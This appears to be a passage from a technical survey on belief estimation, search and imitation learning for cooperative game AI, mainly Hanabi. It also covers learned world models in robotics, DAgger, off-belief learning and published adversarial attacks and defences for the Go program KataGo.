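The best measurement of belief quality comes from familiar play. Hu, Lerer and colleagues compared three beliefs on 1,000 games played by a blueprint without search: an exact belief, a learned belief, and one based only on the literal content of hints. The learned belief predicted the hidden cards much better than the literal one. It was less accurate than the exact belief, especially late in the game, when a team is also most likely to be down to one life.

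They also found that a better blueprint policy does not make up for poor beliefs. They split 24 hours of training between the blueprint and the belief network. The blueprint kept improving as its share grew, but the score with search peaked when the blueprint got about 18 hours and the belief network got six. Beyond that, search lost more from worse beliefs than it gained from the stronger blueprint.

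### Policy and belief can fail on the same history

Search can correct a policy only where its estimates are better than the policy's. The rules of the game provide information that doesn't depend on the policy's training games, but the belief network usually learns from games that resemble them. In piKL3, the two sets of games overlap almost completely. The best response learned by playing with the human model, and the belief network learned from games between that best response and a close copy of the human model. A history that is rare in one set is therefore probably rare in the other.

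The policy and belief networks may also make the same mistake. If a hint about a single new card nearly always means "play this" in the training games, the policy learns to play such cards and the belief network learns to predict that they are playable. When an unfamiliar partner gives the hint for another reason, the policy still selects the card and the belief network still predicts that it is playable. The rollouts then favor the play too, because they start from hands in which the card is playable.

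Suppose, for illustration, that on turns with one life left, the policy proposes a fatal play 1% of the time and the belief network badly overrates the card 5% of the time. If the errors were independent, both would occur on 0.05% of these turns. If the belief network is instead wrong in half of the cases where the policy is wrong, both errors occur on 0.5% of these turns, ten times as often. Measuring each network's accuracy separately would not reveal the difference.

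The overlap is smaller in one important case. The belief network of Jacob and colleagues learned from games between copies of the imitation policy, not from the human games. These simulated games include the policy's own blunders, and the simulator records which cards the players held. The belief network can therefore learn that the cards the policy would play after one of its own odd moves often do not fit. This may partly explain why search prevented so many collapses in self-play, but it helps much less when a person with other conventions leads the game into positions that two copies of the policy would not reach.

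### When the partner also searches

A player's beliefs can also be wrong when the partner searches. Suppose the blueprint would have the partner give a hint if the player holds hand A and discard if the player holds hand B. The player holds hand A, but the partner finds in simulation that discarding is 0.1 points better, and discards. The player assumes that the partner follows the blueprint and wrongly rules out hand A. SPARTA's guarantee requires correct beliefs, so it no longer applies.

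The drop from 24.48 to 24.34 in Hu, Lerer and colleagues' Learned Belief Search was modest, and two searchers still scored more than the blueprint alone. The blueprint was already strong, and each searcher departed from it only when the expected gain exceeded 0.05 points, so the other player probably still interpreted most moves correctly.

A common anchor limits the damage by keeping both players near the policy that each assumes the other follows. Suppose the anchor's likely moves differ in value by at most one point, and the players sample from the piKL rule. At λ = 2, search changes the probability of any of these moves by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.6, which barely affects the other player's inferences. At λ = 0.1, the factor could be as high as 22,000, which can reverse them. This bound doesn't apply to a player who always takes the top-ranked move, but such a player still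 departs from the anchor's choice less often when λ is high.

This is consistent with the self-play results of Jacob and colleagues, in which a second searcher lowered the score without a penalty and raised it with one. Hu and colleagues relied on the same effect when they generated the training games for their human model with two independent searchers. They also describe a sound alternative, in which only one player searches and the new model learns only from that player's moves. The method of Sokota, Farina and colleagues depends even more on staying close to the blueprint because, unlike SPARTA and joint fine-tuning, it always plays the searched policy.

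The problem matters for games with people because people search too. Lerer and colleagues cite an observation from *The Hanabi Challenge* that human players typically start from a convention and then look for the best move on their own, assuming that their partners will follow it. A person playing with piKL3 is therefore much like a second independent searcher. piKL3 cannot repeat the person's reasoning the way one copy of SPARTA can repeat another's by using the same random numbers. A common anchor helps only if the cloned policy resembles that person's habits.

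Even an accurate model of what the partner usually does may not be enough. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) analyses a simplified finesse, without colours, in which one hint leads to two correct plays. It shows why players need to know what the others know about the strategies in use. A program may know that its partner understands finesses, but if the partner doubts that the program understands them too, the partner will read the program's hint differently.

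### Allowing for random moves by the partner

The simplest repair is to assume that the partner sometimes moves at random. If a share ε of moves is random and 20 moves are legal, the model becomes

π′(m | c) = (1 − ε) π(m | c) + ε/20

No hand that fits the rules can now drop to zero probability. If the original model gave the partner's move zero probability for every remaining hand, all hands get the same factor of ε/20, and the belief changes only through the move's literal content. This seems the right response to an unexplained move. In the example where one unexpected hint raised a hand's probability from 1% to 100%, it would instead rise to 79% with ε = 0.05 and 45% with ε = 0.2.

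The assumption lowers scores when the partner is predictable. Lerer and colleagues needed some of this uncertainty to let two players search independently without emptying their lists. When players required an expected gain of 0.2 points before leaving the blueprint, the average score was 24.18 with an uncertainty of 0.05, 24.12 with 0.1 and 23.57 with 0.2. These players differed from the blueprint only when they searched, so the best uncertainty setting for play with people could be higher.

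Assuming that the partner sometimes moves at random does little to correct a misread convention. In the example with the green card, the hint is not surprising under the model, so setting ε = 0.1 lowers the estimated chance that the card is playable only from 84% to 82%. To get that estimate below the limit of 59%, the program would have to assume that about 79% of the partner's moves are random, which would discard nearly all the useful information in them.

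Allowing for a second convention works better. Suppose the program considers it equally likely that the partner shares its convention or gives this hint with a probability of 0.20 whatever the card is. The average probability of the hint is then 0.40 if the card is playable and 0.125 if it is not. The program now gives the card a 58% chance of being playable, which is just low enough for the search to discard. Earlier moves could also show which kind of partner is more likely, although this hint gives almost no evidence either way.

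### Using only the literal content

A program can avoid misreading hints by ignoring the partner's reasons for giving them. Its belief then includes everything that follows from the rules and the visible cards, but nothing inferred from the partner's choice of move. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) calls this a grounded belief. In the green-card example, the belief stays at 30% and the search prevents the fatal play.

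At each step, their training method treats all past moves as if a fixed policy π₀ had made them, and all future moves as if the policy in training will make them. If π₀ moves at random, past hints reveal only their literal content, but training still assumes sensible replies. The resulting policy is level 1. Level 2 is trained as if level 1 had made the past moves, and each later level uses the one before it in the same way, adding one step of inference.

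The researchers tested every level in self-play and with a policy cloned from human games:

| Policy | Self-play | With the cloned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, literal content only | 20.92 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 16.03 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 16.76 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 8.55 |

Level 1 scored nearly 21 points without any conventions, which is a strong result, and it did much better with the cloned policy than other-play did. It knew both the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards it played. But one step of inference added about 2.5 points in both settings, and the next two steps together added only 0.7. A little inference about the partner's reasons therefore seems worth the risk, at least on average.

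These policies did not search, so the experiment does not measure how a grounded belief would change the number of fatal plays that search prevents. A program that used a grounded belief on every turn would also ignore hints that people expect it to understand.

A narrower use would be to consult the grounded belief only before a play with one life left, when a misread hint does the most damage and wrongly rejecting a play often loses little. In the running example, even a play that is certain to succeed gains only one point over discarding. Wrongly rejecting a play would lose more near the end of the game, when a team may have no time left to replace an inferred card with a known one.

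### Training beliefs on many partners

Another remedy is to train the belief network on many conventions, so that it can recognise which one a new partner follows. Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, tested this with two pools of Hanabi policies. The first contained 13 SAD policies, which averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves but 6.26 with one another. The second contained 12 other-play policies, which averaged 23.1 with copies of themselves and 16.88 with one another. They trained belief networks on games played by one, six or 12 policies and tested them on policies not used in training. Networks trained on several policies predicted the hidden cards almost as well as a network trained on the test policy itself.

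They then used the beliefs for search. The searcher was a best response to six policies from one pool, and its partners were the pool's remaining policies. One version of the best response also took the internal state of the six-partner belief network as input, so it could use that network's information about the partner without searching. In the last two rows, the partners were other-play policies, but the belief networks came from the SAD pool.

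| Test partners and source of beliefs | Best response | No search | One-partner belief | Six-partner belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD, beliefs from SAD | Plain | 10.29 | 11.32 | 12.01 |
| SAD, beliefs from SAD | With belief input | 12.36 | 12.03 | 12.47 |
| Other-play, beliefs from other-play | Plain | 17.49 | 17.81 | 18.31 |
| Other-play, beliefs from other-play | With belief input | 18.30 | 17.99 | 18.41 |
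| Other-play, beliefs from SAD | Plain | 17.49 | 18.47 | 18.54 |
| Other-play, beliefs from SAD | With belief input | 18.11 | 18.68 | 18.99 |

All the searches drew their simulated partners at random from the six training policies, so the last two columns differ only in the belief. With the plain best response, the six-partner belief scored 0.69 points more than the one-partner belief in the SAD pool and 0.50 more in the other-play pool. The evidence for these differences is moderate (one-sided p-values of about 0.08 and 0.04). Search with a one-partner belief lowered the average in two rows. This supports the concern that search can lower scores when its belief is suited to the wrong partner, but the drops are small compared with the standard errors of about one point.

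When the best response already had the belief input, search with the six-partner belief added only about 0.1 points within each pool, which could easily be chance. In the test with beliefs from the other pool, which is closer to playing with a stranger, search helped both versions of the best response. With the plain version, however, the six-partner belief was only 0.07 points better than the one-partner belief. Variety among partners trained with one method may therefore help little with partners from outside it.

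Muglich and colleagues suspect that a belief network generalises best if it was trained on many policies, or on at least one that coordinates well with the new partner. If so, beliefs will tend to be worst with partners whose conventions are unlike any in the training pool, and the policy itself is also most likely to fail with those partners. The design of piKL3's human model does not add this kind of variety, because its simulated players differ in strength but share one anchor.

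Ataraxos, the Stratego program by Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, uses a method that needs less computation. To help its belief network handle positions that people reach and self-play does not, the researchers trained it with dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any single pattern. The program won 15 games, drew four and lost one against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, and won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. These results show that a belief network trained only on self-play can be good enough against people, but not how much dropout contributed. Unfamiliar play is also less of a problem in Stratego than in Hanabi. In a two-player game with opposed interests, an opponent who departs from sound play usually loses by it, whereas in Hanabi a misunderstanding hurts both players.

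Human games could supply variety that no pool of programs has. The records from Board Game Arena show which cards each player held, so researchers could train a belief network on them. Jacob and colleagues used simulated games instead because an unlimited supply prevents overfitting. Training on both might work better, since simulated games would cover the program's own odd moves and human games would teach the network what people mean by their moves. Researchers could also use the 4,000 human games that Jacob and colleagues set aside for testing to check any belief network. About 84% of the cards it gives an 84% chance of being playable should be playable, and the same should be true within the most unfamiliar histories.

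## When the simulator or the value estimate is wrong

A Hanabi program's beliefs can be wrong, but once it has sampled a hand, the rules determine exactly what each move does, regardless of its training data. Learned Belief Search relies on this, since Hu, Lerer and colleagues designed it for settings where a model of the environment and the other players' policies are available. Most robots have no such model, so researchers often train a network to predict what an action will do. Even in Hanabi, the program still has to estimate how well the rest of the game will go.

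### Learning the simulator from human games

A Hanabi program that was not given the rules would have to learn from human games what happens when someone plays a card. In those games, cards played right after a hint nearly always fitted, so a network could match the records by learning that a freshly hinted card always fits. When the partner hints the doomed 2, the network would then predict that playing it scores a point. Every rollout would therefore support a move that the policy is already likely to choose.

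As with the policy itself, more records of the same kind would not help. Yu (2026) proves this in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* with two environments that each offer two actions. The first action is worth half a point in both, while the second is worth a full point in one environment and nothing in the other. The demonstrator always takes the first action, so the demonstrations are identical. A learner that takes the second action with probability p falls short of the best choice by an average of (1 − p)/2 in the first environment and p/2 in the other, so in one of them it loses at least a quarter of a point. A clone never takes the second action, so it loses half a point in the first environment. Trying the second action once would show which environment the learner is in.

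Records can also mislead about common moves if people acted on information that the records leave out. Suppose half the players in some position know from earlier games that their partner's hint means "play this". They play the card and succeed 95% of the time. The other half have an unfamiliar partner and discard the card, which they could have played successfully only 30% of the time. In the records, playing the card succeeds 95% of the time, but a program that always played it would succeed only 62.5% of the time.

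A network that learns to predict outcomes from the history and the move would learn the 95% figure. The usual Hanabi search avoids this error because it samples the cards before it evaluates any move. A belief network trained on the same games would average over both groups of players and give the card a 62.5% chance of fitting.

### Predicting a future is not the same as comparing moves

Some recent robot systems predict what will happen next, for example as a short video, and then infer which action goes with that future. Yu shows that this does not by itself make a system any better at choosing actions than a clone. If it learns perfectly from demonstrations and samples from its predictions, it takes each action a with the same probability as the demonstrators:

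Σ_y p(y | τ) × p(a | τ, y) = p(a | τ)

Here y is a possible future and τ is the history.

Suppose that, with one life left, people play a doubtful card 90% of the time and discard it 10% of the time, and that the card fits in 30% of cases. The system predicts a 27% chance of a successful play, a 63% chance of a lost game and a 10% chance of a safe discard. The first two outcomes both result from playing the card, so the system plays it 90% of the time, even though it correctly predicts that doing so will usually lose the game.

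Picking the best of several predicted futures could make matters worse. If a successful play leads to 21 points and a discard to 20, the successful play is the best future whenever it appears in the sample. With ten sampled futures, it appears about 96% of the time, and the system then plays the card. The system can therefore choose a bad move because one sampled outcome was lucky. Yu's equivalence result does not cover systems that select futures this way.

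To compare moves, a program needs the probability of each future given a particular move. The same predictions can supply it:

p(y | τ, a) = p(y | τ) × p(a | τ, y) / p(a | τ)

The probability that playing the card loses the game is 0.63 × 1 / 0.90 = 70%. A program that does this calculation for every move and ranks the moves by expected score would choose to discard. But the formula works only for moves that people sometimes made, and only if the records include everything that influenced both the move and its outcome.

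Yu's proofs assume unlimited data and perfect training, so learning to predict futures may still help a real system learn faster or make better use of video. Yu suggests testing whether a system can predict the results of several specified actions from the same situation, and whether comparing the predictions improves its choices. In Hanabi, the rules already provide much of what such a system would have to learn, but not how a partner will respond.

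### SAILOR learns from its own mistakes

There is good evidence from robotics that search can work even when the simulator is entirely learned. Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, built a system for controlling simulated robot arms from camera images. SAILOR starts with a policy cloned from demonstrations. It has no access to the true physics or the true reward when it plans, so it learns three further components:

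- A world model predicts how a compressed description of the scene changes after each action.
- A reward model scores how closely a predicted scene resembles those in the demonstrations.
- Five value networks estimate the reward still to come when the simulated steps end.

The cloned policy first proposes the next eight actions. SAILOR samples 256 sets of corrections to this plan and simulates each corrected plan in the world model. It then gives each one the value

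Σ_h γ^h R(z_h) + γ^8 V(z_8), with h running from 0 to 7

where z_h is the predicted scene after h steps, R is the reward model, V is the estimate from the value networks and γ is a discount of 0.997. SAILOR moves its sampling towards the corrections that scored best and repeats the process for six rounds. It carries out only the first action of the final plan before planning again.

If SAILOR learned only from demonstrations, its world model would be weakest where the cloned policy is weakest. Jain and colleagues therefore also trained the world model on the robot's own trials, which show what happens after the policy's mistakes. Half of its training data came from the demonstrations and half from the trials. The cloned policy ran the first 20% of these trials alone, and the full system with search ran the rest. The researchers also retrained the cloned policy from time to time on the actions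 the search had chosen.

SAILOR succeeded more often than the cloned policy on all 12 tasks tested, such as opening a door or fitting a tool into a slot, with between one and 100 demonstrations per task. On some tasks, the cloned policy was also trained on five to ten times as many demonstrations, up to 200, but it stopped improving at about 100 and still did worse than SAILOR. Another method learned from trials with a similar reward model, but without a world model or search. It could not match SAILOR even with five times as many trial steps, so the trials alone probably do not explain the gain.

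One of their checks resembles the comparison that is missing for Hanabi. They let the cloned policy continue until it failed, returned the robot to a point where it could still succeed, and let SAILOR finish the task. SAILOR avoided the failure in the examples they show, but these illustrations don't establish how many failures the search prevented.

SAILOR is strong evidence that a learned simulator can work in some situations where the cloned policy fails. But it needed between 100,000 and 500,000 steps of practice per task, and it acted without a partner. That many moves would fill about 1,500 to 7,700 two-player games of Hanabi. A program can easily play that many games with a simulated partner, but they would not correct its model of people. Hu and colleagues collected only 224 valid games with human experts.

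### When the ranking of moves survives

A search does not need accurate values to choose the right move. Let e(a) be the error in the estimated value of move a. The search ranks a safe move s above a fatal move f if

Q(τ, s) − Q(τ, f) > e(f) − e(s)

If the simulation underrates every move by five points, the errors cancel when the search compares moves. The search wrongly ranks the fatal move f above the safe move s only if it overrates f relative to s by more than the true gap between their values. With a penalty for departing from the anchor policy π, the search favors s only if the true gap exceeds this difference in errors plus the threshold λ ln(π(f)/π(s)).

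In Hanabi, the errors in different moves' estimated values often do not cancel. A rollout from an unfamiliar history starts in a situation where the policy may play badly. In the example with 18 points and one life left, every simulated game continues after a discard. After the doubtful play, only 30% continue, and the rest end immediately with an exact score of zero. Bad play later in the rollout therefore lowers the estimated value of the discard more than that of the doubtful play.

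Suppose the true final scores are 20 points for discarding and 6.3 for playing, but the simulated players lose an extra x points on average in every game that continues. The estimated gap is then

(20 − x) − (6.3 − 0.3x) = 13.7 − 0.7x

Without a penalty, the search still discards unless x is above 19.6, when the simulated players lose nearly everything. At λ = 2, the gap has to exceed 7.6 points for the search to discard, so it makes the fatal play once x is above about 8.7. The simulated players would lose that much if they collapsed in a little over 40% of the games that continue.

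This is a realistic concern when the rollouts sample moves from an imitation policy. By the estimate given earlier, the policy of Jacob and colleagues lost everything in about half of its self-play games when it sampled its moves and in about 8% when it took the most likely move. These figures come from whole games that start with three lives, so they are only a rough guide to positions with one life left. Still, they suggest that rollouts should use the most likely moves, at least for the program's own seat.

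If the search stops its rollouts early and adds a value estimate, the direction of the estimate's error also matters. A network that overestimates unfamiliar positions raises the value of moves that keep the game going, which helps the search reject an immediately fatal play. But it also raises the value of a misleading hint if the partner's fatal mistake would come after the last simulated step.

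### The winning move usually looks too good

Even if the errors average zero, the search tends to overrate the move with the highest estimate. Suppose 20 moves are all truly worth ten points, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of two points. The highest estimate will average about 13.7 points, which is about 3.7 too high. With five moves the average excess is 2.3 points, and with two it is 1.1.

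The choice loses no points by itself in this example, because the moves are equally good, but it can replace a move that the partner expects. If one of the 20 is the move people usually make, the highest-rated of the other 19 will look about 3.7 points better on average. At λ = 2, that advantage cancels a human preference of about six to one for the usual move.

A large true gap gives much more protection. Suppose only one move is safe and worth 20 points, while the other 19 are worth 6.3 each. With the same errors, the estimate for the best-looking bad move would average about ten points, far below the safe move. The errors would need a standard deviation of more than seven points before the best-looking bad move typically matched the safe one.

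More rollouts reduce the part of the bias that comes from random sampling. With 250 rollouts per move and a standard error of 0.5 points, the highest-scoring of 20 equally good moves would be overestimated by only about 0.9 points. The program could also remove this bias by evaluating that move again with fresh rollouts. Neither remedy corrects errors in a value network, because every rollout that reaches the same position gets the same wrong value.

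SAILOR reduces this risk by lowering its value estimate when the outputs of its five value networks differ. It averages the estimates of two networks chosen at random and subtracts a penalty that grows with the spread of all five. Jain and colleagues tested whether a larger search would exploit errors in the learned models. Performance improved as the number of samples increased to the usual 256, and did not fall with eight times as many.

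This result is encouraging, but the test is milder than it sounds. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, increasing the number of samples from 256 to 2,048 would raise the expected excess only from about 2.8 to 3.4 standard deviations. An ensemble also cannot detect an error that all of its networks share.

### Attacks on strong Go programs

The clearest evidence of rare value errors comes from Go, a board game in which two players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human, learned from games against itself, and its search uses the exact rules of the game. Like the chess programs described earlier, it uses a policy network to guide a tree search and a value network to estimate its chance of winning from each position it reaches.

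In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker to find KataGo's weaknesses. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not see its parameters. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,000 test games. It lost 97.3% of games when it searched 4,096 lines per move, 82% with a million and 72% with ten million, although the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Searching ten million lines takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

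The attacker is not a good Go player, and human amateurs can beat it. It wins because KataGo's value network misjudges the ring. The network typically gives KataGo more than a 99% chance of winning for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that KataGo still estimates a high chance of winning many moves after the game is irreversibly lost. If saving the ring and abandoning it both appear to win, the search has no basis for choosing to save it. More search helps only if some of the simulated lines reach the capture.

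Wang and colleagues also found an attack that exploits a much simpler mistake. The attacker tricks KataGo's policy network into passing too early, then passes as well, which ends the game with the attacker ahead. When KataGo played without search, the attacker won 99.9% of games. When KataGo searched just eight lines per move, the attacker won 15% of games with its usual method and 88% when it simulated KataGo's search exactly.

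In principle, a short search should catch this kind of mistake, because the game ends within two moves and the rules give an exact result. The 15% fits that expectation, but the 88% shows that a very small search can still miss the danger. The researchers trained this attacker only against KataGo without search, so comparing it with the ring attack is not entirely fair.

#### Defences and the latest results

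*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who were already starting a small share of its training games from positions containing such rings. The researchers attacked networks from that training run. The second was nine alternating rounds of attack and defence on an older network. For the third, they trained a program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether stones are safe, and that this rule fails on large rings.

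The table shows how often newly trained attackers won. The first row is from Wang and colleagues, and the others are from Tseng and colleagues.

| Defence | Lines searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Training from known ring positions (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

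All three defended programs still lost to variants of the ring attack. Because the vision transformer also lost, convolutional networks are unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play training, in which a program plays only against opponents that choose moves the same way it does.

Tseng and colleagues also found that, after each round of defence, the program usually beat the attackers it had already met when it searched as few as 16 lines per move. The defence generalised less well to new attackers. A separate attacker won 81% of games against the final program when the program searched 512 lines, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Search can therefore protect substantially against some attacks and much less against others.

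These tests do not cover KataGo's newest networks. The KataGo project reports on its website that it added its first transformer networks to the training run on 25 August 2026 and was switching its self-play games to them. They are stronger than the earlier networks, but strength alone did not prevent the ring attack before.

### Do the Go results carry over to cooperative games?

The Go results show that a search relying on a value network can fail even when the rules are known exactly, as they are in Hanabi. But the attackers in Go were trained specifically to exploit their target, while a Hanabi partner shares the program's goal and will reach a position the network misjudges only by accident or through different habits. A Hanabi program can also avoid the value network by playing its rollouts to the end, as Jacob and colleagues did, though it then depends on how well the simulated players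 finish the game.

Rare errors can also occur without an attacker. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) examines programs of the same general type as KataGo in Connect Four and Chomp, two small games in which an exact solver can check every move. The programs played well on average but persistently failed to find the exact sequences of moves that perfect play requires. Training them with the solver's answers substantially reduced these failures, but Hanabi programs have no such solver for the whole game.

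Weaknesses are harder to find in a cooperative game, because a partner can always ruin the score by playing badly on purpose, and the low score is then no evidence of a flaw in the program. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a method that avoids such sabotage by requiring the attacking partner to play rationally. The method found weaknesses in fixed policies, and the researchers also tested it on a layout of the cooperative game Overcooked. These experiments covered trained policies, not search with a value network. A similar test in Hanabi could look for partners who play sensibly by their own conventions but still cause a program that uses search to lose its last life.

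## Training or abstaining instead of planning

Search corrects a policy's mistakes during the game, one move at a time. Researchers could instead correct the policy once, before anyone plays, and there is good evidence that this can work. Dizdarević and colleagues used further training, without any search, to cut zero-score games in two-player self-play from more than 11% to 0.1% or less. A program could also avoid a ruinous move by stopping when it detects an unfamiliar game history. These alternatives need much less computation per move than search, but each has requirements and weaknesses.

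### Expert corrections on the learner's own histories

Expert games rarely show how to recover from mistakes that experts don't make. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, collects the missing examples. Ross and colleagues introduced it in 2011, and it works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's games.
2. Let the policy play, and record the histories it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which move they would make in each of these histories.
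4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert's answers serve only to train the learner. In the simplest version, the learner's own moves determine how each game continues, so its mistakes lead to the histories where it needs correction.

This can reduce the bound on the extra cost from order T²ε to order Tε. Let J_t be the expected cost if the learner makes the first t moves and the expert makes the rest. Then J_0 is the expert's cost, J_T is the learner's, and

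J_T − J_0 = Σ_t (J_t − J_{t−1})

J_t and J_{t−1} differ only in who makes move t, after a history produced by the learner's own moves. If the learner and the expert disagree there with probability ε_t, and a wrong move loses at most u when the expert takes over afterwards, each difference is at most uε_t. The differences therefore sum to at most uTε, where ε is the average of the ε_t. This ε also covers errors in histories that follow a mistake, which the error rate in the T²ε bound does not.

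The improvement depends on u staying small as the game gets longer, which means the expert must be able to recover from a wrong move. With 65 moves and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 0.65 points if u is one point. If u is 25 points, the bound is about 16 points, which is no better than the bound for cloning in a game with capped scores.

Some mistakes in Hanabi lose far more points than others. Suppose a wrong move loses half a point on each of 62 ordinary turns and 18 points on each of the three turns when the team has one life left. At an error rate of 1%, the team loses an average of 0.31 points over the ordinary turns and 0.54 over the other three. Corrections on those three turns therefore help the most, but DAgger gives every turn equal weight.

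By DAgger's theorem, after roughly uT rounds, at least one of the trained policies has an extra cost of at most uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the lowest average error that any single available policy could achieve on all the histories collected. The theorem assumes unlimited games in each round and a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have. The bound is useful only if ε_N is small. People often choose different moves in the same Hanabi position, so keeping ε_N small would probably require a single consistent expert to supply the labels.

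#### Evidence for the method

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, with a person supplying the correct steering. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labels. After 15 rounds the kart never fell off the track. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from further away, so the data contained no examples of getting unstuck.

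A more recent robotics study separates the benefit of training on the learner's own histories from the benefit of more data. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to push objects aside and reach a target. With 26,373 labels in each case, the policy succeeded 87.8% of the time when some of the labels were on its own histories, and 66.7% when all of them were on the expert's. The expert was another network, so labels were easy to obtain.

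Foster and colleagues proved that interactive methods such as DAgger cannot improve on cloning with the logarithmic loss in the worst case, even in easy environments. The result assumes nothing about the available policies except that they include the expert's. They still expect interactive methods to help in practice, and say that existing theory is too coarse to explain when.

#### The cost of a human expert

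Twenty rounds of the kart experiment required about 20,000 labels. If a Hanabi expert needed ten seconds per decision, labeling that many would take about 56 hours. Several later methods need fewer labels. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes measuring the novelty of states directly and querying the expert only about new ones. *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, which queries the expert when several copies of the policy disagree or when the task seems likely to fail. The test for likely failure suits Hanabi well because it would direct the expert's time to the turns with one life left.

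A harder problem is that the histories depend on the partner. If the learner plays with copies of itself, the expert corrects the histories that two clones produce. A person with other conventions will produce different histories, which the error rate in the theorem doesn't cover. The expert's answers also assume a convention, so when a hint makes no sense under that convention, the expert has to guess what it meant, and another expert may guess differently.

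### Training on wider experience

Off-belief learning needs neither human games nor an expert. It interprets past moves as if a fixed policy π₀ had made them and assumes sensible play from then on. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu et al.) illustrates the effect with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet. Either player can also quit for a small reward.

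Policies trained by self-play use the light as a code, but separate training runs can produce opposite codes. Pairs of policies from different runs therefore score +10 about half the time and −10 the other half. Policies trained by off-belief learning with a random π₀ treat the light as meaningless, because a random player would switch it on equally often for either pet. Alice therefore gives up points to show Bob the pet, and they score 5 points whichever runs their policies come from.

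Hu and colleagues proved that the method has only one solution for a given π₀:

π₁(a | τ) ∝ exp(Q(τ, a) / temperature)

Here Q is the value of a move if π₀ produced the history and π₁ makes all later moves. The temperature controls how often π₁ chooses lower-valued moves. The beliefs depend only on π₀, so π₁ cannot change what its past moves mean. On the last turn, the rules and the beliefs determine the value of every move, and these values determine π₁ on that turn. The same reasoning then determines π₁ on each earlier turn, back to the first.

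Policies from separate training runs of the fourth level averaged 23.76 points when paired with one another in Hanabi. Other-play averaged 21.77, and SAD, a self-play method, averaged 2.52. In *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans*, Hu, Wu and Foerster report that many Hanabi players found these policies more intuitive than earlier ones, but give no numbers.

The method is similar to search. To train each move, it samples the hidden cards from a belief network, simulates play until the player's next turn and adds a value estimate. Unlike search, it stores the result in the policy, so the program doesn't have to simulate anything during a game. But the policy can still fail in histories that rarely came up in training, and Hu and colleagues note that it cannot adapt to a partner within a game as people often can.

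#### Off-team learning

*Off-Team Learning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) addresses two kinds of unfamiliar history in off-belief learning. One affects the belief network, which at the first level learns from games between random players. These games score almost nothing and end early, but training then uses the network in the much longer games of a policy that averages about 20 points.

The remedy is to generate histories with the stronger policy but still learn the beliefs that are correct for the weaker one. At each step, the program samples a hand from the current belief network, simulates one move by the weaker policy and trains the network on the resulting hand and history. If the network's beliefs are correct on one turn, they help it learn correct beliefs on the next.

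Cui and colleagues tested this in a harder version of Hanabi with two lives, and in one variant they did not filter out illegal hands. In that variant, the ordinary belief network produced a legal hand on only about 83% of turns, and separately trained first-level policies averaged 16.71 points when paired. The new method raised these figures to more than 99.5% and to 21.15 points.

The other kind of unfamiliar history comes from new partners. Cui and colleagues trained policies partly on 3,200 games generated by a test partner, while keeping the off-belief interpretation of past moves. The test partners were a policy cloned from human games and an other-play policy that mostly hints ranks. The table shows how many games ended with the loss of all lives, with the last column calculated by subtraction.

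| Partner | Training | Games lost | Trained policy at fault | Partner at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | Ordinary | 6,144 | 663 | 5,481 |
| Cloned policy | With its games | 5,239 | 473 | 4,766 |
| Rank-hinting policy | Ordinary | 6,891 | 1,619 | 5,272 |
| Rank-hinting policy | With its games | 6,048 | 1,208 | 4,840 |

If these counts cover 25,000 games per row (5,000 for each of five trained policies), the share of games lost with the cloned policy fell from about 25% to 21%. The trained policy caused 29% fewer of these losses. But the clone would have caused 715 of the 905 avoided losses, so the trained policy may have become easier for the clone to understand or led it into fewer confusing histories.

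The average score with the clone rose from 16.19 to 16.64, an increase of only about 1.5 standard errors. Training on the clone's games gave no clear benefit with the rank-hinting policy, whose games were not in the training data. The average score with that partner was 14.33, compared with 14.47 after ordinary training. Training on more varied games therefore seems to help mainly with the kinds of partner that appear in them.

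Newer work tries to include more kinds of partners. Dizdarević and colleagues describe ADVERSITY, a 2023 method for producing skilled policies with diverse conventions. In their benchmark, though, off-belief learning scored higher with human-like partners than fictitious co-play, which trains on a varied population.

### Recognising an unfamiliar history and stopping

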